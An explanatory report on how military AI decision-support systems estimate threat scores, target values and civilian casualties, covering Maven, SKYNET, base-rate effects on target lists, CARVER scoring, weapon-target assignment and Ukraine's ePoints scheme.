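# Algorithmic estimates of threat, target value and casualties in military decisions

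## What do armies ask software to estimate before an attack?

Before an attack, armed forces estimate whether a person or object is hostile, how much its loss would hurt the enemy, and how many other people the attack would kill. Staff officers and intelligence analysts used to make these estimates themselves from photographs, intercepted messages and weapons tables. Many now come from AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give a person an assessment, ranking or recommendation but leave the decision to that person. By early 2026, every US combatant command, the top tier of American military headquarters, held licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Israel has reportedly used two systems of its own, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza.

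### One building, from suspicion to strike

Suppose rockets are landing on a coastal town, and the army defending it suspects that the enemy stores them in a two-storey warehouse some thirty kilometres inland, across the road from a block of flats. The warehouse enters the targeting cycle, in which the army sets its aims, finds, vets and approves targets, strikes them and assesses the result. The American manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several countries' versions into four. In practice, staffs work on several phases at once and go back over earlier ones.

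The commander begins with an aim, such as halving the rocket fire within a week. Software contributes little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting a campaign's goals as more aspiration than reality, though they add that wargaming software may influence those goals indirectly.

Next, the army has to establish that the warehouse serves the enemy's war effort. An analyst working by hand fills a target folder with satellite pictures, intercepts and informants' reports, and argues that the lorries arriving at night are consistent with a rocket store. Software can check thousands of buildings for such patterns. It can give each building a threat score, a number expressing how strongly data indicate that a person, object or state is hostile or dangerous, and pass those above a set threshold to an analyst as possible targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar procedure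 for people, who become potential targets because data on their daily habits correlate with those of existing suspects. But a food wholesaler also receives lorries at night, and if its score is above the threshold, it becomes a false positive, meaning a person or object wrongly marked as a threat or a military target.

US doctrine has two checks on targets. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command review what a target really is. In validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily mischaracterise, or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that image classifiers can attach high confidence to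 wrong answers. If a classifier confidently mislabels a warehouse as a military target, staff may see no need to have it vetted.

If the warehouse passes, the next estimate is its target value, a rank or number for how much destroying it is expected to help the attacker. Specialists called targeteers have traditionally worked this out factor by factor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have them consider how much the target matters to the larger system it belongs to, how long its loss would take to affect the front, how quickly the enemy could repair or replace it, and how much disruption the target could absorb and still function. If the enemy can restock from another depot in two days, destroying the warehouse interrupts supply for only two days. Software helps by modelling how damage spreads from one system to another, for instance from the electricity grid to fuel production, and by keeping the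 ranked list of targets. When the list holds more targets than the force can attack in a given period, planners draw a cut line across it, and a small change in estimated value can move the warehouse from one side to the other.

Planners then choose a weapon through "weaponeering", the calculation of how many weapons of which type will produce a wanted effect. The inputs include the size, shape and hardness of the building and the angle at which the bomb falls. Programs have long done the arithmetic, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that newer AI tools can reliably take over the whole task from experienced planners. A separate calculation gives the chance that the aircraft will get through enemy defences, bad weather and mechanical failure to release its bomb.

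Armies use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines the result as an approximation. Trained and certified staff produce a casualty estimate, here the predicted number of civilians killed or injured, for a specific weapon and building. Software can run the method faster and, some commentators hope, improve it by mapping the critical infrastructure around the target. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid anyone to settle the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the region, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

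The commander approves the list, units receive their orders, and those carrying out the attack check again that the warehouse is still what the folder describes. This check matters because the standard planning time for an air strike is 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and a family can move into an empty flat in that time. Urgent targets go through the same steps faster, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may then know the target in less detail. Analysts later compare pictures from before and after the strike, increasingly with software, and their findings are used to draw up the next list. If they wrongly conclude that the rockets survived, the warehouse may be listed again.

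Older, manual methods are also prone to error. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, American air planners have recently kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands have held different copies. A planner with an outdated copy of the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals and schools, can target one of them by mistake. Large staffs and elaborate procedures did not prevent NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

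### Measurements, predictions and recommendations

A commander considering an attack on a warehouse may see a dozen numbers of different kinds about it on a screen. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish software that describes, software that predicts and software that recommends, and a single system may do all three.

"The building is forty metres long" and "eleven lorries came last night" are measurements. A camera may miss a lorry, but someone can look again. "There are probably rockets inside" and "six civilians will die" belong with predictions because they go beyond what anyone has observed. Their accuracy depends on how closely this warehouse resembles the earlier cases used to build the model. They are also harder to check, since the strike may destroy the evidence of what the building contained.

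"Hit it at three in the morning with the smaller bomb" is a recommendation. It combines predictions with a preference about what matters, such as how much extra risk to the flats is worth accepting to be sure of destroying the rockets. Two officers could agree on every fact about the warehouse and still disagree about the recommendation without either being mistaken.

These differences tend to be hard to see on the screen. A threat score of 87 appears next to a length of 40 metres and looks just as reliable, though the length is a measurement of the building and the score comes from a comparison with other buildings. Even plain data can mislead when it passes automatically from one machine to another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of weather data sent this way. The person who receives it may not know its limits, or whether a forecaster ever looked at it, and may make a risky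 targeting decision based on expired information.

### Who decides, and who judges

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It doesn't need to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. An AI decision-support system produces an output, which leads to harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. That person is the safeguard against errors such as mistaking a wholesaler for a rocket store.

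Whether a human or the system decides to engage a target depends on settings as much as on hardware. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system, which detects and selects targets. In manual mode, a human operator then decides whether to engage; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. The crew can configure the same launcher, radar and software for either mode.

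When armed forces defend these tools, they stress that a human makes the decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in March 2026, adding that AI could reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Even if he is right, officers can differ greatly in how closely they examine each case. One might read the whole warehouse folder, ask for a new picture of the flats and send the case back. Another might have two hundred cases to clear in a ten-hour shift, or three minutes for each. Both make the final decision, but the second officer mostly approves choices already made by whoever selected the data, set the threshold and decided which buildings would appear on the screen.

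Blanchard and Bruun call someone in that position a passive approver, and argue that at the extreme a decision-support system then effectively works as an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), likewise find that the usual assumption that a human makes the decision can hide insufficient involvement and critical thinking. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the description of such tools as mere aids, because software that identifies and nominates targets can reduce or displace human involvement in legally significant choices. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns working conditions (time, staffing, the right to say no), which differ between headquarters and which an outsider can't infer from the label "decision support".

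### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when software marks a wholesaler as a rocket depot and an officer approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, displaced families move into a block of flats, but the software shows no alert, so an officer who would once have asked who was living there does not.

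Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting or discounting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Here the software's warning that the flats are full is correct, but the officer dismisses it because last week's was a false alarm. Both definitions depend on accuracy, so an officer who defers to a system in conditions where it is nearly always right shows no bias.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system according to how accurate it is in the case at hand. This is difficult because accuracy can vary with the setting. A system that is right nine times in ten overall might be almost faultless on isolated depots and poor in crowded towns. An officer looking at a warehouse in a crowded town needs the accuracy figure for crowded towns, which often nobody has. An image classifier trained on tanks in European winters may fail in a desert, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco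 report that operators generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically or to warn them when an output is more likely to be wrong.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, puts three duties on those who plan and order attacks.

The principle of distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building such as a warehouse counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

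The rule of precautions in attack requires armies to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, including through their choice of weapon and timing. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Putting something on a target list satisfies none of these duties. NATO reminds its staffs that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. In that assessment, a threat score is relevant to distinction, while the casualty estimate and the target value are relevant to proportionality. Somebody must still weigh deaths in the flats against rockets that will not be fired, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey (2025) warns in *The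 erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that heavy reliance on computed figures may displace this judgement and make civilian harm seem normal.

### What people expect from the software

Supporters expect better information and fewer mistakes. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarises their case as more accurate operations and closer compliance with the law. If every planner works from one current database, nobody bombs a clinic because a spreadsheet was out of date. Officers who no longer copy data between files also have more time to study the warehouse and the flats.

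Critics expect officers to approve the software's estimates without scrutiny, and doubt that they will use the time saved to study them. Armies buy these systems largely for speed, and *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the think tank IAPS, lists faster targeting cycles and a shorter decision loop among the attractions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour wider adoption but concede much of the criticism. They expect pressure from above to use fewer people and less time, and they expect officers to check less because they assume the system has "already" cross-checked everything. They think AI could reduce or increase civilian harm, depending on how well leaders implement the tools and oversee their use.

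Others expect officers to ignore useful advice from the software. Officers are responsible for the strikes they order, and some will trust their own reading of a grainy image over a score they cannot check, especially after a few false alarms. They would then go ahead with a strike even if the software correctly warned that families were in the flats.

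## How does software score a person or an object as a threat?

Most threat scores measure how closely a person or object resembles known threats. Software compares records about a person with records about known fighters, or searches pictures for shapes like those of known weapons and vehicles. In both cases, people first classify a set of examples, and an algorithm then calculates a score based on similarity to those examples.

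### Scoring people from records

Suppose an army wants to find the fighters in a city of a million adults and can collect the city's phone records. Its analysts begin with a list of people they believe to be fighters and a list of people they take to be ordinary residents. Data scientists call these judgements "labels".

Developers then choose features, meaning measurable facts that might separate the two groups. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this for SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Slides among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents list rarely used phones that only receive calls, frequent SIM card or handset swaps, phones that are often switched off, repeated visits to places of interest, and common contacts. The method relies on combinations of these features because any one of them means little. Plenty of people, for example, switch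 off a phone to save the battery.

A simple algorithm averages the known fighters into one typical profile and scores everyone else by how much they differ from it. A random forest, which is more powerful, builds many decision trees, each from a different random part of the data. Each tree classifies a person through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "more than three SIM cards this month?" The score can then be the share of trees that classify the person as a fighter.

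Developers test the trained model on labelled people they kept out of the training data. Then they run it on the whole city, and somebody picks a threshold score. Israel's Lavender reportedly scores residents of Gaza in this general way.

### Detecting objects in pictures

To label images for training, people go through thousands of photographs, draw a box round each object and name it, for example as a tank, lorry or launcher. A neural network, which is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, predicts boxes and names for the same photographs, and training changes the numbers until the predictions match the labels. One algorithm typically needs 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *The world this wiki*, a secondhand online summary. Given a new picture, the network produces boxes, each with a name and a confidence value, such as "tank, 0.83". The operator sees the boxes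 whose confidence value is above the threshold.

Video is harder to analyse. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, sent its first algorithms to US special forces in Somalia that year. The algorithms assessed each frame separately, so the box marking an object would appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book about the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the flicker distracted operators, that the software "was also picking up everything", and that analysts soon stopped using it. A specialist then worked with the analysts on the settings. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, which could hide a weapon on the shoulder. During a later raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

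Even a correct detection doesn't establish that an object is a threat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a vehicle that Maven detected, and human observers had missed, near the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim. Whoever was right, Maven's detection gave the commander no information about the vehicle's passengers.

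In *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (Defense One, 2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that "you need to have layers", meaning corroboration from other sources, to tell combatants from non-combatants. Whitworth was head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) at the time, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. He also wanted Maven to flag anomalies, such as an enemy truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that suddenly becomes busy. An anomaly score measures departure from a baseline, so it can flag a threat that nobody thought to label, but it can also flag harmless events, such as a food delivery on an unusual night.

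### What the threshold decides

Suppose that 30,000 of the million adults in the city are fighters. (These numbers are invented.) At one setting, the model flags 90% of the fighters and 3% of everyone else. That is 27,000 fighters and 29,100 of the 970,000 other residents, so only 48% of the 56,100 people on the list are fighters.

Both error rates sounded small. But non-fighters outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so a small share of them is still a crowd. Statisticians call the proportion of fighters in the population the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters that the model finds and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the proportion of fighters on the list is

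*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Now somebody raises the threshold. The model finds only 70% of the fighters but clears 99.5% of the others.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Other people flagged | 29,100 | 4,850 |
| Length of the list | 56,100 | 25,850 |
| Share of the list who are fighters | 48% | 81% |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 9,000 |

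Moving the threshold changes the length of the list and its error rate, even if the model and data stay the same. The person who sets the threshold may be a developer or staff officer whom the approving commander never meets.

People who score near the threshold are much less likely to be fighters than the average person on the list. If a headquarters works through its first list and asks for a longer one, moving from the higher setting to the lower one adds 30,250 people, of whom 6,000, or about one in five, are fighters. Checking all 56,100 people on the longer list would take 18,700 hours at twenty minutes a file.

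The share of flagged people who are fighters depends as much on how common fighters are in the population as on the model. In a city with 3,000 fighters among a million adults, the higher threshold would flag 2,100 fighters and 4,985 other people, so that share would drop from 81% to 30%. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the percentage of people classified correctly, doesn't show this. At the lower threshold in the first city, the model classifies 96.8% of residents correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 97% correctly.

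The acceptable number of errors depends on what happens to people who score above the threshold. A list that is half wrong may be a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it would be a terrible basis for a strike. Location also matters. Manson told Hendrix that the US military would probably accept more risk from algorithms at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city.

The law does not set a percentage of doubt above which a person must be treated as a civilian. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define how much doubt is enough. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that the US Defense Department's manual at the time of the SKYNET debate rejected any such legal presumption and asked commanders for a good-faith decision based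 on the available information. The manual did not set a threshold for doubt either.

### Why a score of 80 need not mean 80%

A score of 80 can mean different things in different systems. In a random forest, it may mean that 80% of the decision trees classified the person as a fighter. In another system it may be a rank, or a total of points for suspicious behaviour. An officer is likely to read it as an 80% chance that the person is a fighter, but that is correct only if about 80 of every 100 people who receive an 80 are fighters. Checking this requires following up a large number of cases, and in war often nobody learns whether the people scored were fighters.

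The mix of examples used in training can badly distort the score. Fighters are rare, so developers may train on equal numbers of fighters and other residents to give the algorithm enough fighters to learn from. In that sample, a score of 80 might be accurate, with four fighters for every non-fighter among the people who receive it. In the first city, which has 32 non-fighters for each fighter, the same score would go to four fighters for every 32 other people, so the chance that a person with that score is a fighter is about 11%.

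Confidence values on image detections need the same checking because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned, a classifier can be highly confident and wrong. A reviewer can at least compare the detection with the image. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. An operator reviews the video, sees no weapon and goes no further. Someone reviewing a phone-record score has no image to check, and rereading the records that produced the score will mostly lead to the same suspicion. An independent check therefore requires new information, such as an informant's account or direct surveillance.

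### SKYNET and the labels it learned from

A model learns to reproduce its labels, including the mistaken ones. If analysts have wrongly labeled some fighters' drivers and cousins as fighters, the model will flag more drivers and cousins as fighters. Testing may not reveal the error, because the same analysts labeled the people in the test set.

SKYNET is the best-documented example of software that scores people as threats. NSA staff described it in a June 2012 presentation, which The Intercept published in *SKYNET* (2015). They had the phones of a few known al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to find others who behaved similarly, among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. They had 80 features to work with, and couriers stood out partly because they travelled more than most people.

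The staff had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities for known couriers. They held back each pair in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked whether it could find the missing one among 100,000 random Pakistani identifiers, all of which they assumed to be innocent. When set to catch half the couriers, the simple average-profile method wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest wrongly flagged 0.18% at the same setting. To get more examples, the staff searched the agency's reports for the word "courier" and kept mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

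Even these low rates produce thousands of false positives when applied to a whole country. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 false positives. At 0.008% there would still be 4,400. If Pakistan had a hypothetical 200 such couriers, the improved model would find 100 of them in a list of 4,500 people, and about 98% of the list would be wrong.

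The extra labels are also questionable. A phone number in a report about couriers may belong to someone the courier called. The staff also kept only numbers with interesting travel patterns, so they chose new examples partly for the behaviour that the model was supposed to discover. After the change, known couriers ranked slightly lower among all 55 million, by the staff's own measure.

When they ran the model across Pakistan, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They took this as a sign of being "on the right track". The result does show that the model had detected some pattern, but it measures agreement with the agency's earlier choices of whom to watch, some of which may have been mistakes.

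The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as working for Al Jazeera. The slide also lists his number in the US database of terrorist suspects, so the agency could count the result as a success. A journalist who covers militants may well travel like a courier, and phone records alone can't show which he is.

In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said that random forests were a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. He was surely right, given that there were only seven couriers. Missing one adds 14 percentage points to the miss rate, and if the couriers belonged to connected groups, the test partly measured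 whether couriers resemble their own colleagues. Jim Treinen of the security firm ProtectWise agreed that such a small training set risked making the results look too good.

The replies concerned how the NSA used the scores. Treinen expected human analysts to make the final decisions. *Just Security* reports that Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* questioned whether SKYNET was used as a basis for targeting at all. *Just Security* itself says metadata was more likely one source among several, alongside informants and observers, who also make mistakes. This is a fair answer to headlines about an algorithm killing thousands, but it doesn't lower the error rates. The effect of those errors depends on how much weight later analysts gave the score, which the slides don't show. Even perfect accuracy would not have settled the legal question, because, as *Just Security* notes, belonging to a suspect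 network does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

### Maven and the conditions it learned in

A model trained on accurate labels can also fail because conditions have changed, as when a classifier trained on images of tanks in winter is used in a desert. Models of people are just as vulnerable. When a city is bombarded, families move from shelter to shelter, share phones and switch them off to save power, so a model trained on peacetime records may mistake ordinary residents for fighters.

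Maven has had several such failures. According to *The world this wiki*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background behind people walking was jungle instead of dust. Manson explains in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026) that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms weren't adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. US forces gathered more satellite imagery and had contractors retrain the models overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, which helped. But the same online summary puts the errors long afterwards at about ten wrong detections per square kilometre, which would mean 10,000 across 1,000 square kilometres. The base-rate problem applies here too, because most ground has no tank on it.

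Published accuracy figures for Maven vary widely. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after the first combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were incorrect. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats the 60% and 84% figures.

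These percentages may measure different things. "More than half of detections incorrect" describes the boxes on the screen, as the 48% in the worked example does. "Identified 60% of objects" sounds more like the share of real tanks that the software found, which was 90% in the example. Depending on its threshold, a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The 2024 figures are out of date. Whitworth told Defense One in 2025 that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%, which he credited to continuous work on the models and more computing power. By the time he retired that November, NGA's models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*. These figures measure speed and volume, not accuracy. If the error rate stayed the same, more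 detections would mean more mistakes.

MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in ‘Year of AI,’ Whitworth Says* reported that NGA has also introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which describes what a model does and how well. The agency has accredited two models, one of them within Maven. None of these announcements includes a new accuracy rate. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the agency's handling of Maven in *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, but the final report and its single recommendation are secret.

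SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) calls computer vision mature and attributes the remaining gap to slow adoption rather than accuracy. This is plausible for the two tasks it discusses, detecting changes against a known baseline and tracking vehicles, vessels and launchers over time, especially where analysts know the site and can check the picture. However, Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that recognising targets from a moving drone had not yet succeeded on the US drones she had investigated, although Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Part of the difficulty was fitting the software to many different aircraft and boats. She told Hendrix that on a small boat, spray on the lens could make the algorithm lose the ship it was following.

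## How is the value of a target turned into a number?

A high threat score suggests that a vehicle belongs to the enemy, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle is worth a missile. A rocket launcher and a lorry carrying a field kitchen might both score 95. An army with one missile left needs a second number, the target value, to choose between them.

### Ranking targets by hand

The US Army calls its procedure target value analysis. Teaching material from the US Army Intelligence Center describes the result as "a relative ranking of worth", meant to show which attacks bring the greatest benefit for the resources used. Intelligence officers first work out what the enemy commander needs for each course of action he might take. If he wants to cross a river, his bridging equipment is a high-value target. The staff then wargame their own plan against his and draw up a high-payoff target list of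 the high-value targets whose loss would most help their plan.

Suppose the defending commander wants the enemy to cross because she has an ambush waiting on the far bank. The bridging equipment is still essential to the enemy, but destroying it would spoil her plan, so it comes off the high-payoff list. If she gives up the ambush, the equipment goes back on the list.

Special operations forces score targets with a method called CARVER, named after its six factors. In the U.S. Army's *Target Analysis Process* (2014), analysts rate each factor by how desirable it makes an attack and enter the numbers in a matrix. The U.S. food regulator, the FDA, adapted CARVER to protect food plants from sabotage and gives a one-line definition of each factor. It defines criticality as the public-health and economic impact of an attack, while for an army it is the target's importance to the enemy. The table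 scores two imaginary targets from 1 to 5 on each factor.

| Factor | Electricity substation | Fuel pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality (importance to the enemy) | 5 | 3 |
| Accessibility (can attackers reach it and get away?) | 2 | 4 |
| Recuperability (how slowly would the enemy recover?) | 5 | 3 |
| Vulnerability (how easy is the attack?) | 3 | 5 |
| Effect (direct loss from the attack) | 5 | 3 |
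| Recognisability (how easily can attackers identify it?) | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 23 |

The pumping station scores one point higher than the substation, largely because it is easier to find and damage. If the staff count criticality double, the substation leads by 27 to 26. Adding the scores without weights treats a point of recognisability as worth the same as a point of criticality, and nobody has measured whether it is. Analysts settle the individual scores through experience and argument, and another team could easily have given the substation a 3 for recognisability, which would have made the unweighted totals equal.

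### Dividing missiles between targets

Once targets have values, a program can work out how to share weapons among them. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its simplest form, the army chooses the number of weapons *x* to fire at each target so as to minimise the sum, over all targets, of

*V*(1 − *p*)^*x*,

where *V* is the target's value and *p* is the chance that one weapon destroys it. The chance that all *x* weapons fail is (1 − *p*)^*x*, so the sum is the total value that the army expects to survive the attack.

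In this example, two missiles can be fired at two targets. Target A has a value of 10, and each missile has a 0.5 chance of destroying it. Target B has a value of 6, and each missile has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. The table gives the expected total value of the surviving targets for each way of assigning the missiles, first with these numbers and then with A's value raised to 30.

| Plan | A worth 10 | A worth 30 |
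|---|---|---|
| Both missiles at A | 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 | 7.5 + 6 = **13.5** |
| One at each | 5 + 1.2 = **6.2** | 15 + 1.2 = 16.2 |
| Both at B | 10 + 0.24 = 10.24 | 30 + 0.24 = 30.24 |

The best plan is to fire one missile at each target if A is valued at 10, but both at A if it is valued at 30. The plan changes at a value of 19.2. A is worth more than B in both cases, so a ranked list would be the same. The formula depends on how many times more A is worth than B, which is much harder to determine than which is worth more. Target value analysis, as the Intelligence Center describes it, gives only a relative ranking.

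Somebody has to supply that ratio. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) treats *V* as a given parameter. The commander receives a result such as "two missiles to A, expected surviving value 13.5". The arithmetic is correct, but the result doesn't show that the plan depends on an officer having entered 30 where a colleague might have entered 15. A commander who doubts the plan will learn more by asking who chose the 30 than by having the program checked. The same caution applies to ranked targets in larger platforms such as the Maven Smart System.

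Software can calculate part of *V*. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign interceptors to targets. It gives each target one weight for its intrinsic priority or threat level and another for its relevance to the mission, such as its distance from defended assets or its predicted time to impact. This is sensible for incoming missiles, because a radar can measure distance and speed better than an officer can guess them. But a designer still has to decide how much a ten-second difference in warning time should count relative to a bigger warhead.

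Armies want a computer for this because the number of possible plans grows very fast as weapons and targets are added. Two missiles and two targets allow three plans. Two hundred different launchers and two hundred targets allow about 10^460, and *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* reports that a problem of this size takes at least several tens of minutes to solve. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. One shortcut, which usually comes close to the best plan, assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most expected value. In the first example, the first missile goes to A, where it removes 5. The second would remove 2.5 from A or 4.8 from B, so it goes to B.

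The formula also assumes that missiles fail independently, as set out in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026). Suppose A's 0.5 reflects an even chance that the target has already driven away. A second missile fired at the same place then adds nothing. With A worth 30, firing both at A would leave an expected surviving value of 21, worse than the 16.2 from firing one at each target.

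The same paper adds the cost of the weapons as a second quantity to minimise, since expensive missiles can be used only once. A common approach subtracts one loss from the other, which requires target value and missile cost to be in the same unit. Someone must then decide what a tank or a person is worth in equipment, as Ukraine has done.

### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, usually called ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. It assigns points to each type of Russian target. A unit that hits a target uploads video of the strike, and analysts in Kyiv check the footage. The unit can then spend its points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online store, the Brave1 Market. People, rather than an algorithm, set the values, and the analysts award the points after the strike. But crews know roughly how many points a target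 will earn when they choose what to attack. The scheme is also a rare case in which an army's target values became public.

Front-line units had ordered more than $2 billion of goods by November 2026, according to Mukhina (2026) in Euromaidan Press. That month, Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) valued the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point.

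Ukraine's current list of target values is secret, as The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reported in May. The fullest published version dates from autumn 2025 and appears in *Ukraine gamifies the war* (2025), in which Vision IAS, an Indian exam-coaching firm, summarises a press report.

| Target | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 |
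| Drone pilot killed | 25 |
| Soldier captured | 120 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher | 70 |

At $115 a point, killing an infantryman earns a unit about $1,400 of equipment. The figure of 40 points for a tank is doubtful, because The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August that a destroyed tank was down to eight. If that is right and still holds, a tank is now worth fewer points than one infantryman, rather than more than three.

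The values have changed a good deal. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, killing a soldier originally earned two points, then six after Russia began sending small groups forward on foot and on motorbikes. In September 2025 Ukraine doubled the reward to 12. In March 2026 *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, announced points for snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation, with a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems. In April the ministry set the reward for drone operators at twice that for infantrymen and, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*, dropped the distance limit on rewards for locating drone crews. The 2025 list already valued drone operators at about double, so either the announcement restated the old ratio or the values had changed in between.

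The latest change, on 4 December 2026, gave short-range air-defence units five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed, according to Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. The jет drones fly faster and are harder to shoot down. The ministry hopes the bonus will get units to use fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets against them, RBC-Ukraine's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів* reports.

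### Did the points change what crews attack?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister and then as defence minister, said in April 2026 that raising the points for Russian personnel had "paid off". He told the Kyiv Independent that more than 35,300 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in March. That is nearly twice the 18,000 killed or wounded that The Independent reported for drone units in the scheme in September 2025.

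The increase is probably real, but the points did not cause all of it. Ukraine raised the reward because Russia was sending more infantry forward, which also gave crews more soldiers to hit. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less cover. And crews who are rewarded for filmed kills will film more of them, which raises the recorded total even if the true total does not change. A comparison with units outside the scheme would help, but Fedorov told the BBC in 2025 that 90–95% of fighting units had already joined.

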